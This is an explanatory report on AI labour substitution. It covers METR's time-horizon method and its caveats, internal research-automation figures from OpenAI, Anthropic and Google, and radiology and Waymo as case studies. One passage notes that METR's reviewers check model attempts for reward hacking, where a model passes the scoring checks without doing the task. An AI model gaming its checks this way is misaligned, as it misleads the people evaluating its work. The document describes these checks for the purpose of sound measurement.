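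Mistakes that the client doesn't notice are worse. If a builder discovers that the bathroom plan is wrong, the client can go back to the freelancer, who may have to redo the work, refund the money or live with a bad review. A client who uses an AI has usually agreed to check the output and has nobody to go back to. A business could sell AI-made designs with a guarantee, but it would need people to check them or enough money to cover the failures. It would need a lot of either at a success rate of 41%, though at 95% the guarantee might cost less than hiring freelancers.

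*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) suggests how much these omissions matter. Hong tried six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, the research group behind the Capabilities Index. None of the models, including the two at the top of Epoch's own index, met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

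## METR's time horizon: how long a task AI can finish

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both report percentages, which mean little unless the reader knows how hard the tasks were. METR instead expresses a model's ability in hours of human work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR plots these horizons against the models' release dates. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, people who share the chart are often suggesting that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers.

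When METR announced the paper (2025), it said that agents often had the skills for each step of a task but struggled to string many steps together. Longer tasks should therefore be harder for them, so METR measured length. In the first tests, the time a task took people strongly predicted whether a model would succeed. But METR also noted that agents could not reliably do the work of a remote executive assistant, and it was already unsure how the measure related to ordinary work.

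### Timing people, then testing models

The version of the test that METR used until mid-2026 has about 230 tasks. The shortest take a person a second and the longest take more than 20 hours. Some involve writing a single function or training a classifier, while the hardest are small machine-learning research problems. Each has written instructions and a program that scores the result.

METR first hires people to do the tasks and times them. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity with about five years' experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the models, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the task counts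 as four hours long. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that about four people attempted a typical task. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human time, often because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's estimate instead.

METR puts a model in a harness and has it attempt every task six to eight times without help. Each attempt passes or fails. Software and human reviewers also look for reward hacking, in which a model passes the scoring program's checks without doing the task.

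Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the model's results:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon and β is the slope, which determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The curve has the same form as the one behind Epoch's index, but uses hours of human work instead of an abstract difficulty score. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from one hour to two makes as much difference as going from ten to twenty. METR chooses the values of *h* and β that best match the model's successes and failures.

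The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the model works on it. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

### What 50% leaves out

Few employers would keep somebody who failed at half of what they attempted, so METR also reports an 80% horizon. The gap between the two depends on the slope. For a model with a horizon of 16 hours and a slope of 0.6, the formula gives these chances of success:

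| Human time for the task | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 32 hours | 35% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 65% |
| 4 hours | 77% |
| 2 hours | 86% |
| 1 hour | 92% |

An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39. Each halving of the task's length adds 0.6 to the logarithm of the odds, so going from 50% to 80% takes 1.39/0.6, or 2.3, halvings. The task at 80% is therefore about a fifth as long as the task at 50%, or 3 hours and 14 minutes. GPT-5's ratio was close to this. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's figures for it as 2 hours and 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%.

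On the same curve, the 99% horizon would be about 1/200 of the 50% horizon, or five minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. To measure one, it would need many more very short tasks with reliable human times, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result. METR expects high-reliability horizons to grow at a similar rate to lower-reliability ones.

A model with a 50% chance of success at a given task length can still consistently succeed at some tasks of that length and consistently fail at others. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Across 26 models, Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's attempts at a task all had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent.

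This limits how much a client gains by trying again. If each attempt independently had even odds, at least one of three would succeed 87.5% of the time. With GPT-5's pattern, and even odds on the third of tasks with mixed results, at least one of three attempts would succeed on only 62.5% of the tasks, and the client would still have to recognize the good result. But a firm whose work repeats could find out which tasks the model always gets right and give it only those.

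### From one hour to 27

| METR's result from | Model | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Best model at the time | About 1 hour |
| April 2025 | o3 | 1 hour 32 minutes |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | 1 hour 50 minutes |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 50 minutes |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours |
| November 2026 | Best public models, on new tasks | Up to 27 hours |

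*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the growth from 2019 through 2025 at a little less than two doublings a year. METR's update of November 20, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. The first and last rows of the table suggest a doubling about every four months, but that comparison is rough because METR changed the tasks in between.

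In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. After the result for Opus 4.6, Cotra thought that forecast was much too low. The November figure is close to the original forecast, although it comes from different tasks.

METR needed new tasks because it had nearly run out of ones that the best models failed. In January 2026, it increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). Within weeks, even the larger set was nearly saturated, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). When a model fails few of the longest tasks, the data hardly constrain the point where its curve crosses 50%. For Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, so it could not have measured a 27-hour horizon properly with the old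 tasks.

### How far the hours can move

In a research note from March, METR (2026) examined how much its results depended on its methods. The choice of tasks mattered most, often changing the horizon by a factor of two in either direction. For example, leaving out the public tasks, about 15% of the total, reduced the horizon for Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from a handful of machine-learning tasks at which the model was exceptionally good. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR suspects that the drop simply shows how much a few tasks can affect the result.

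The shape of the curve can also give a better model a shorter 50% horizon. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and a logistic curve can only fit those failures by sloping more gently, which moves the 50% point toward longer tasks. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

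The real model's 80% horizon was therefore a little over an hour, about a tenth of its 50% horizon rather than a fifth. If the ratio for the newest models is between a tenth and a fifth, a 50% horizon of 27 hours corresponds to an 80% horizon of about three to five hours. The 80% horizon is more useful for a business that can't check everything.

The human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of its expert estimates within a factor of four. The longest listed times are the most likely to be overestimates, which inflates the horizons of the best models. METR's rough correction would lower those horizons by about 30%, but the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

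*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found a bias in the opposite direction. METR averages only the successful human attempts. If two engineers finish a task in about six hours and two others fail, the task counts as six hours long, though a typical engineer would probably need longer. Taking failures into account raised the horizons by 28–47%. ErnestScribbler also calculated that if all the human times were wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of that size in the November result would put the true figure anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

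The doubling time is much more certain, and changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. If all the tasks really take people 2.3 times as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon is too low by the same factor and the doubling time stays the same. But an error that grew with task length would affect the doubling time. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its fastest people, those tasks would look too short compared with the easy ones, and METR would be underestimating how fast horizons grow. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this and has asked METR for the data.

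### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

Even perfect timings would only help if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. Nguyen and Fithian checked this using 26 models' results on 228 of METR's tasks. They estimated each task's difficulty for AI from which models had solved it, then compared that with how long the task takes people. Over the whole range, longer tasks were clearly harder. But between 2 and 30 minutes the relationship almost disappeared, and the average 30-minute task was barely harder for the models than the average 2-minute task.

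A model could therefore need much less improvement to go from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's straight-line relationship between task difficulty and the logarithm of human time with one that can bend. Their version predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than the straight-line version on all 12 measures they used.

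The correction substantially changes the estimates for GPT-4-era models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, moving some outside METR's published confidence intervals, but it makes little difference to the strongest models. Nguyen and Fithian don't challenge the exponential growth, but they warn that nobody knows whether the relationship stays straight for tasks longer than about 30 hours. If there is another flat stretch there, a modest improvement in a model could raise its horizon from a day to a week.

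They also calculated an ability score for each model without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and better than the corrected horizons they had calculated. METR's chart may therefore be a better record of models' general software ability than of how many hours of work they can do.

### Why the tasks are mostly software

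METR wants tasks that are self-contained, have a clear definition of success and can be scored automatically. Programming tasks fit well because a computer can run the finished code and check what it does. METR also prioritizes tests that help it assess the risks from autonomous AI, and software skills matter a great deal for whether AI could speed up AI research.

METR later studied other domains and found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. If the software horizon is 27 hours, a horizon two orders of magnitude shorter would be about 16 minutes.

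A time horizon hardly applies in some domains, because AI success depends little on how long a task takes people. A model that succeeds 40% of the time at every task length, for example, has no 50% horizon. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR found only a weak relationship between human time and AI success in video understanding. They add that a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues found the same for a broad range of economically relevant tasks. On the Remote Labor Index, success didn't fall with task length at all.

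The method produces usable results for mathematics. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied it to a collection of mathematical programming problems and also tried a curve with a different shape. Both curves gave similar model rankings and similar horizons. But the paper treats a horizon as a summary of results on one benchmark, because it depends on which people set the times and which problems are in the collection. A claim that AI has "a 27-hour horizon" is therefore incomplete unless it names the kind of work.

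### Tasks that need judgment

The November update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on coding and optimization, such as making a program run as fast as possible. The 27-hour figure also comes from tasks whose answers can be checked.

Models did less well on work that needs judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two such tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

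A test designer has to decide what is worth measuring, guess how a model might pass without having the ability being tested, and notice if the test would be too expensive to run. No program can check these decisions, and the designer may learn that they were wrong only months later. Scoring an argument is a smaller job, but it also requires telling a real objection from one that only sounds good. Developers have improved models at coding and mathematics with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. This training is harder to do when nobody can quickly tell whether an attempt succeeded.

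Two tasks are not much evidence about judgment in general, and METR set a high standard, a test it would want to use, which many human proposals would presumably miss. Kinniment and colleagues also report that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticized AI evaluations, told MIT Technology Review that the more creative tests were a welcome change and that the models' weakness on open-ended tasks did not surprise him. The failure still matters for substitution. People who evaluate AI for a living spend much of their time deciding what to test, so a model that only writes the code for someone else's test is assisting them.

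### A day's horizon and a day's work

METR says that an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can automate all jobs. Even within software, METR bases its horizons on how long tasks take people who have never seen them before. Suppose an engineer who has maintained a program for three years can fix a fault in one hour, while a contractor needs eight hours, mostly to learn how the program works. METR would count this as an eight-hour task. A model with an eight-hour horizon would have an even chance of doing what the experienced engineer does in one hour, so a firm could not assume that the model would get through the engineer's whole day of work. Unless its harness saves good notes, the model would also have to learn the program again the next day.

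METR's tasks are also cleaner than most work. They come with complete instructions, don't require the model to deal with other people, and are scored by a program that checks whether the work is good enough. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring. For example, code that passes every test can still be too badly organized for colleagues to maintain.

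Short tasks also don't add up to a long one. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each do one. A multi-hour task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals another fault that only makes sense to someone who remembers the earlier repairs. Many jobs contain both kinds of work. A tax office might give 500 simple returns to a model with a horizon of only an hour or two, if it was reliable enough on each one, but a single long audit would need a much longer horizon, even if it took fewer hours in total than the returns.

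The best check on the chart would be a record of which real tasks models complete when people use them at work. AI companies have begun to publish such records for their own research. Naam (2026) points out in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the horizons that OpenAI and Google report are far shorter than those extrapolated from METR's data.

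## AI doing research inside the companies that build it

AI companies use their own models more heavily than almost any customer. Their researchers get new models first, know how to work with them and write a lot of code, which is what models do best. If AI can already replace skilled office workers anywhere, it is probably at these companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have published figures on how much of their work AI does, but each measures something different.

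### How OpenAI scores its agents

OpenAI's post *Research acceleration* (September 6, 2026) explains how the company checks whether coding agents do what its researchers ask. OpenAI uses records that cover most of the agents' work. An AI classifier judges whether each task succeeded, and OpenAI leaves out tasks whose outcome is uncertain. It groups the rest by the estimated time a person would have needed. In the post, "researcher" means anyone in the research organization, including managers and the people who build its infrastructure.

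Leaving out the uncertain cases probably makes the agents look more capable than they are, because tasks with clear outcomes tend to be easy to check, and models do best on those. AI judges can also score work too highly, as the one for the Remote Labor Index did. Judging is easier for OpenAI's classifier, because OpenAI counts only tasks whose outcomes it can establish.

In November OpenAI published a second *Research acceleration* post (2026), which used an updated method and gave success rates for tasks that agents finished without human intervention. The first two rows below are OpenAI's figures, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The last two rows are rough horizons, calculated by drawing METR's logistic curve through each pair of success rates and treating the tasks in the two bands as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long.

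| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 human hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 human hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% horizons are fragile because estimating them means extending the curve far beyond the data. If the October rate for the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the last figure would be 24 minutes. OpenAI also cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so better models may not explain all of the improvement.

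Success depends heavily on the type of work. From August 1 to October 18, agents succeeded without help at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs a finished model for its users. The other 75% were not necessarily failures, because some may have succeeded after a researcher intervened. Such rescues are common. In the six months before the September post, more than half of the successful tasks in the 4–8 hour band had involved at least one intervention. The summary of *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) therefore overstates the result when it reports a 75% failure rate.

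### What OpenAI's researchers still do

The clearest case of substitution in OpenAI's records is a small one, involving technical support for researchers. Several teams used to hold office hours where researchers could get help with failed experiments. Attendance fell during 2026 as coding agents became good at troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Posts also declined in one of the main internal channels where researchers ask other teams for technical support. The agents took over this work, but the people who had done it kept their jobs, and the team that ended its sessions now spends the time on other improvements.

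Agents do much less of the work of deciding what to research. Very little of the text they produce is high-level planning, and OpenAI says people still set priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), researchers OpenAI interviewed criticized the agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop". They said people had come up with the ideas OpenAI sampled from those behind GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that the human advantage in ideas would last.

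OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A 35% success rate on tasks of less than a day doesn't contradict this, because the definition allows for human direction, but a system that needs such direction doesn't replace the person who gives it.

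In October, OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. At OpenAI's list prices, the median researcher's daily use would cost $2,400, or $600,000 over 250 working days. OpenAI presumably pays less to run its own models, but another employer would have to weigh the list price against salaries. Running time is a poor measure of output, since an agent can run all night on an approach that doesn't work.

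In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier agents for three months. That would make six researchers with agents worth about as much as ten without, so each of the six would be doing about two-thirds more. The choice was hypothetical, though, and a team might get through three months on ideas it already had.

### Claude's share of the work at Anthropic

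Anthropic said in an October 2026 securities filing, reported by Infobae, that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Its engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing code line by line. The 90% figure doesn't measure who decided what the code should do or who found errors in the first version.

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. According to The Rundown AI, "led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The estimate weights tasks by human working time, so a long investigation counts for more than a quick fix. It relies partly on Claude's own ratings, which may be too generous.

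In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude diagnosed a broken pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. An engineer who would once have spent the afternoon on the fault now only has to decide, although deciding well may require understanding the repair. This is Level 4 on Google DeepMind's scale of autonomy, where the AI leads and a person gives feedback. It is not full substitution as long as Anthropic needs the engineer's answer. Even so, the rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is very fast, and an engineer can supervise more repairs in a day than anyone could do by hand.

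Anthropic's 26% is not comparable with OpenAI's 46%. Anthropic estimates Claude's share of all research and development work, including work that nobody gave to an AI, while OpenAI measures the success rate only on tasks that researchers chose to delegate. A company could have a high success rate and a low share if its staff delegated very little.

### Whether the research goes faster

METR examined how quickly Anthropic's models were improving. In an assessment published on November 5, it found that their scores on clearly defined tasks were rising at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives a wider interval of about 1.3 to 3 and dates the earlier, slower period from March 2024 to October 2025.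 (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of later AI.)

This is the strongest evidence that AI is changing the pace of research, but it has serious gaps. METR could not observe how Anthropic's research would have progressed without Claude, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative. The measure is a capability index, so Lewis's objection that a point on such an index has no fixed size also applies here.

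*dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a series of notes on the forum LessWrong, redraws the chart and finds that the data also fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. A larger model can be better simply because it is larger, so on this reading AI assistance would explain less of the improvement. Progress after the jump would still be considerably faster than before it.

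*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google DeepMind's safety report for the model of that name, finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's own AI research and development. Some parts of the work are becoming automated, but people remain involved.

A large gain in one part of research can easily produce only a small gain overall. *My picture of the present in AI* points out that engineering is only some of the labor in AI research, and that better algorithms require computing power for experiments as well as labor. Better algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of AI progress, and the rest comes from larger training runs and more data.

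Suppose a project takes ten weeks, with four spent writing code, three waiting for experiments to run, and three choosing experiments and interpreting results. If agents make the coding four times as fast, the project takes seven weeks, which is only 1.4 times as fast overall. Even if the coding took no time, the project would be only 1.7 times as fast. So if AI assistance has come close to doubling the pace of research at Anthropic, it must have sped up more than the coding.

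### Twelve minutes or 27 hours

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam thinks these records discredit the best-known charts of AI progress. He was already skeptical of recursive self-improvement in September, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). In November he argued that benchmarks favor tidy tasks that a computer can score, while real work is messy, so horizons based on benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in a company.

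Naam compares a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on September 1 with the internal horizons at OpenAI and Google. It is 133 times as long as OpenAI's and 177 times as long as Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure is close to the 16 minutes that the published success rates imply at 80% success.

The 26.7 hours is extrapolated from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, not measured by METR. It is close to the 27 hours that METR reported in November, but that figure is for 50% success, while the 12 minutes is for 80%. At 50%, METR's 27 hours is about 12 times the 2 hours 13 minutes implied by OpenAI's records. At 80%, the best models' horizon on METR's tasks is probably three to five hours, which is 15 to 25 times the 12 minutes. The gap is therefore much smaller than 133 times, but still very large.

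Even if Anthropic, which has not published comparable data, is far ahead of OpenAI and Google, its lead can't explain much of the gap Naam describes. Kinniment and colleagues found that horizons double about every 3.6 months. A factor of 133 is about seven doublings, so Anthropic would need a lead of more than two years. On Epoch's index, the two companies' best models were practically level in the summer. Naam also compares each company's records with estimates for matching models, which removes most of the effect of any lead, and the ratios are still 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google.

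Another reply is that some requests are impossible or too vague for anyone to fulfill. A researcher may ask an agent to fix a fault that is in another team's code, or to make an experiment work when the idea behind it is wrong. METR has people do most of its tasks first, so it knows that those tasks are possible. Impossible requests can lower an 80% horizon much more than a 50% horizon. If 15% of requests are impossible, an agent has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, but at only 59% of them to reach 50%. If more than 20% are impossible, it can't reach 80% at any task length.

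This would help explain why OpenAI's implied 80% horizon barely moved between March and October while its 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold. But careless mistakes on short tasks would produce the same pattern, and Naam, who writes of a "reliability gap", could reasonably blame those mistakes. To find out which explanation is right, OpenAI would have to give human researchers a sample of the failed requests and count how many they could complete. Some of the agents' failures may also be correct responses, since a competent employee given an impossible request would say so.

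The best-supported reply is that the two kinds of horizon measure different things. METR found that agents do worse on messier work. The human times may differ too, because METR times newcomers, while someone estimating how long a job would take at OpenAI may have in mind a researcher who already knows the code. The same work would then be listed as much longer on METR's chart than in OpenAI's records. OpenAI's figures also exclude any task in which a researcher had to step in. METR's agents get no help either, but their instructions are complete from the start.

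This reply concedes a good deal to Naam, because if it is right, METR's chart is a bad guide to how much of a researcher's work an agent can take over. Naam is less convincing on the speed of improvement. OpenAI's implied 50% horizon doubled about every five months, compared with 3.6 months for METR's. If even that slower pace continued, the horizon would reach a full working day within a year.

None of these figures shows how many researchers the companies need. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends that companies also track their researcher headcount, how researchers spend their time, and the share of the research budget spent on capital such as computing equipment. OpenAI's November post includes a little evidence of this kind. OpenAI's tally of safety and alignment work in workweeks rose 77% between January and September, which the company attributes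 partly to new hires. At least in that area, OpenAI was adding people while its agents took on more of the work.

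## Radiologists and taxi drivers: from doing tasks to replacing workers

Software engineers at AI companies now delegate much of their coding to AI, yet their employers still want them. Similarly, AI has been able to do part of the work of radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other medical images, since about 2017, but the United States now has more radiologists than it did then and pays them better. By contrast, self-driving software can already replace a taxi's driver in several American cities, although it can do almost nothing besides drive.

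### Hinton's forecast after ten years

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do the work better within five years, or ten at most (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*).

The ten years have now passed, and the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10%. Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. In May 2026 employers had 7,469 open radiology postings, 1,470 of which had been open for more than 60 days. Hospitals also ignored the advice about training. Mousa reports in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that they offered a record 1,208 training positions in diagnostic radiology in 2025, 4% more than the year before. AI clearly didn't prevent this growth,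 though it may not have caused any of it, because Americans also got older over this period and more of them had health insurance.

Hinton said in 2025 that the forecast had only been about analyzing images. Read that way, it has held up fairly well.

### What image-reading systems can do

Early radiology systems were narrow. CheXNet, released in 2017, detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. Most radiology models since then have also looked for a single condition in a single type of image, so a radiologist would have to switch between dozens of them to cover a day's work.

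By September 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorized 1,614 medical devices that use AI, 1,230 of them for radiology, according to *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026). However, for all but 61 of the 1,614, the maker had to show only that the product was substantially equivalent to one already on the market, usually without new clinical trials. Mesko also notes that none of the devices uses a large language model or other generative AI. In August the FDA (2026) was still asking how it should regulate devices that do.

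Researchers have meanwhile built much broader systems. DAMO RADAR, which Alibaba's research institute and a Zhejiang University hospital published in September 2026, checks abdominal CT scans for 146 findings at once. According to *RADAR*, the developers trained the system on more than 400,000 examinations and doctors' existing reports on them, so nobody had to mark the images by hand. On 300 patients' scans, it did better on average than 23 of 26 radiologists. The other three, all senior, did slightly better than the system.

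Hollon (2026) reports in *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging* that Neuro-VL, a model trained on nearly a million brain imaging studies, can write full radiology reports, compare a patient's scans over time and answer questions about them. It outperformed the leading general-purpose models, which Hollon says lack access to hospitals' private images. In *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025), radiologists correctly diagnosed 83% of 50 difficult cases, trainees 45%, and GPT-5, the best general-purpose model tested, 30%. GPT-5's score is out of date, but Neuro-VL's lead suggests that general ability still doesn't make up for a lack of relevant training examples.

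### Why hospitals still need radiologists

Reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job. Mousa cites a 2012 study of three hospitals, which found that radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest supervising examinations, advising other doctors, teaching, and checking which scans patients needed.

RADAR cut the time radiologists took to read a scan by 30.7%, according to 新智元's *Hinton错了！中国AI登顶Science，全球首个专家级通用影像AI来了* (2026). If reading takes 36% of the working day, that saves about 11% of the day, and a department of 100 radiologists would still have work for 64 even if AI did all the reading. These figures depend heavily on how much of the day radiologists spend reading. A reader commenting on Mousa's article points out that many radiologists now work from home and do little except read scans, so most of their work would disappear.

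Faster reading also leads doctors to order more scans. In the early 2000s hospitals replaced film with digital images, and at Vancouver General radiologists' productivity on CT scans rose 98% within a year. Results came back faster, so doctors ordered scans they would previously have skipped, such as whole-body CT for accident victims. Imaging per insured American patient rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008. If AI did all the reading and radiologists' other duties grew in line with the number of scans, 56% more scans would be enough to keep all 100 radiologists busy. Nobody knows whether demand would grow that much again.

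Accuracy often falls when a model moves to a new hospital with different scanners and patients. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 86 algorithms in which 81% did worse on outside data. In the six studies it reviewed itself, the typical drop was small, but one model for detecting neck fractures went from correctly clearing 94% of patients without a fracture to 70%. Among 1,000 such patients, that means 300 false alarms instead of 60. The neck fracture study was small and the new patients were older, so this drop is probably close to a worst case.

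This problem seems to be shrinking. RADAR's average score for distinguishing patients with a condition from those without it was 0.913 at its own hospital and about 0.895 at eight others, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A hospital would still want to test RADAR locally, but would have much less reason to expect it to perform much worse there.

A model that beats radiologists on average still makes different mistakes than they do. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, gave Knowable Magazine the example of an AI that finds 95% of lung nodules when radiologists find 90%. Out of 1,000 nodules, the AI misses 50 and a radiologist misses 100. If the radiologist also finds 90% of the 50 that the AI missed, the two together miss only five.

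People who work with a computer tend to rely on it. In a 2004 trial that Mousa describes, specialists who read mammograms without computer prompts found 68% of the cancers, while those with prompts found barely half. Many of them seem to have assumed that an image without a prompt was clean. The software was primitive, but a better system could make the problem worse, because people check less carefully when a machine is nearly always right. A hospital therefore can't assume that having a doctor sign off on the AI's reports makes them much more accurate.

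Having a doctor involved does mean there is someone to hold responsible. The US government's Medicare and Medicaid programs pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Malpractice insurers often refuse to cover diagnoses that software makes alone, and one has a clause called "Absolute AI Exclusion". Insurers worry that a fault in a widely used program could harm many patients before anyone noticed, whereas a careless doctor harms only their own patients.

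Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, thinks the rules are now the main obstacle to replacing radiologists. "We could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment," he said, quoted in AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk*, a commentary that disagrees with him. His view is most plausible for screening mammograms, where doctors read large numbers of similar images and the patient usually has nothing wrong, and much less plausible for urgent cases where a radiologist has to tell a surgeon whether to operate that night.

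A few systems already work without a doctor. IDx-DR can do this because its task is very narrow. It looks for eye damage caused by diabetes, but only in adults who have not already been diagnosed with it, and only from two sharp photographs of the back of the eye. If the pictures are poor, it must stop and refer the patient to a specialist. The manufacturer accepts liability as long as the clinic follows these rules.

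### Waymo takes the whole job

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has done the same with taxi driving. Its cars carry paying passengers with nobody in the driver's seat, but only in areas the company has prepared for. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026) reported that the service provides more than half a million rides a week.

Fortune also reported Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, which found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The company did the analysis itself, but the difference is too large for chance or small errors in the comparison to explain. There is too little data to compare deaths precisely, because American roads have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, or only about three over 270 million miles of average driving.

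People still help the cars. Waymo explained in a 2024 post on "fleet response" that a car in a confusing situation can send a human agent its camera views and a question, such as which lane is closed. The agent answers or suggests a path, and the car's software keeps driving. If each car needed two minutes of help per hour (an invented figure), one agent could look after up to 30 cars, and about 97% of the human driving time would be gone. Other employees clean and charge the cars.

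This is full substitution for nearly all of the ride, because the passenger got across town without anyone driving. A frontier language model can't do this job, although it is far more general than Waymo's software, which can't write text.

Taxi driving was a good candidate for automation because the job involves little besides driving. Apps had already taken over finding customers, choosing routes and collecting fares. Some drivers also lift suitcases or help frail passengers to the door. A Waymo doesn't do this, but most passengers can manage without that help.

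### Three cars in a construction zone

On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that three of the cars had driven into an active construction closure on Highway 101, south of San Francisco. Another had tried to pass highway patrol cars during a traffic break, in which officers drive slowly across the lanes to hold traffic back.

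Waymo said the incidents at the construction site involved no collisions or injuries. It then also stopped freeway rides in its other markets. It had offered them in only five areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026) in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was Waymo's second freeway halt of the year. California's freeway ban lasts until Waymo corrects the problems, but the company's cars were still running on city streets a week later.

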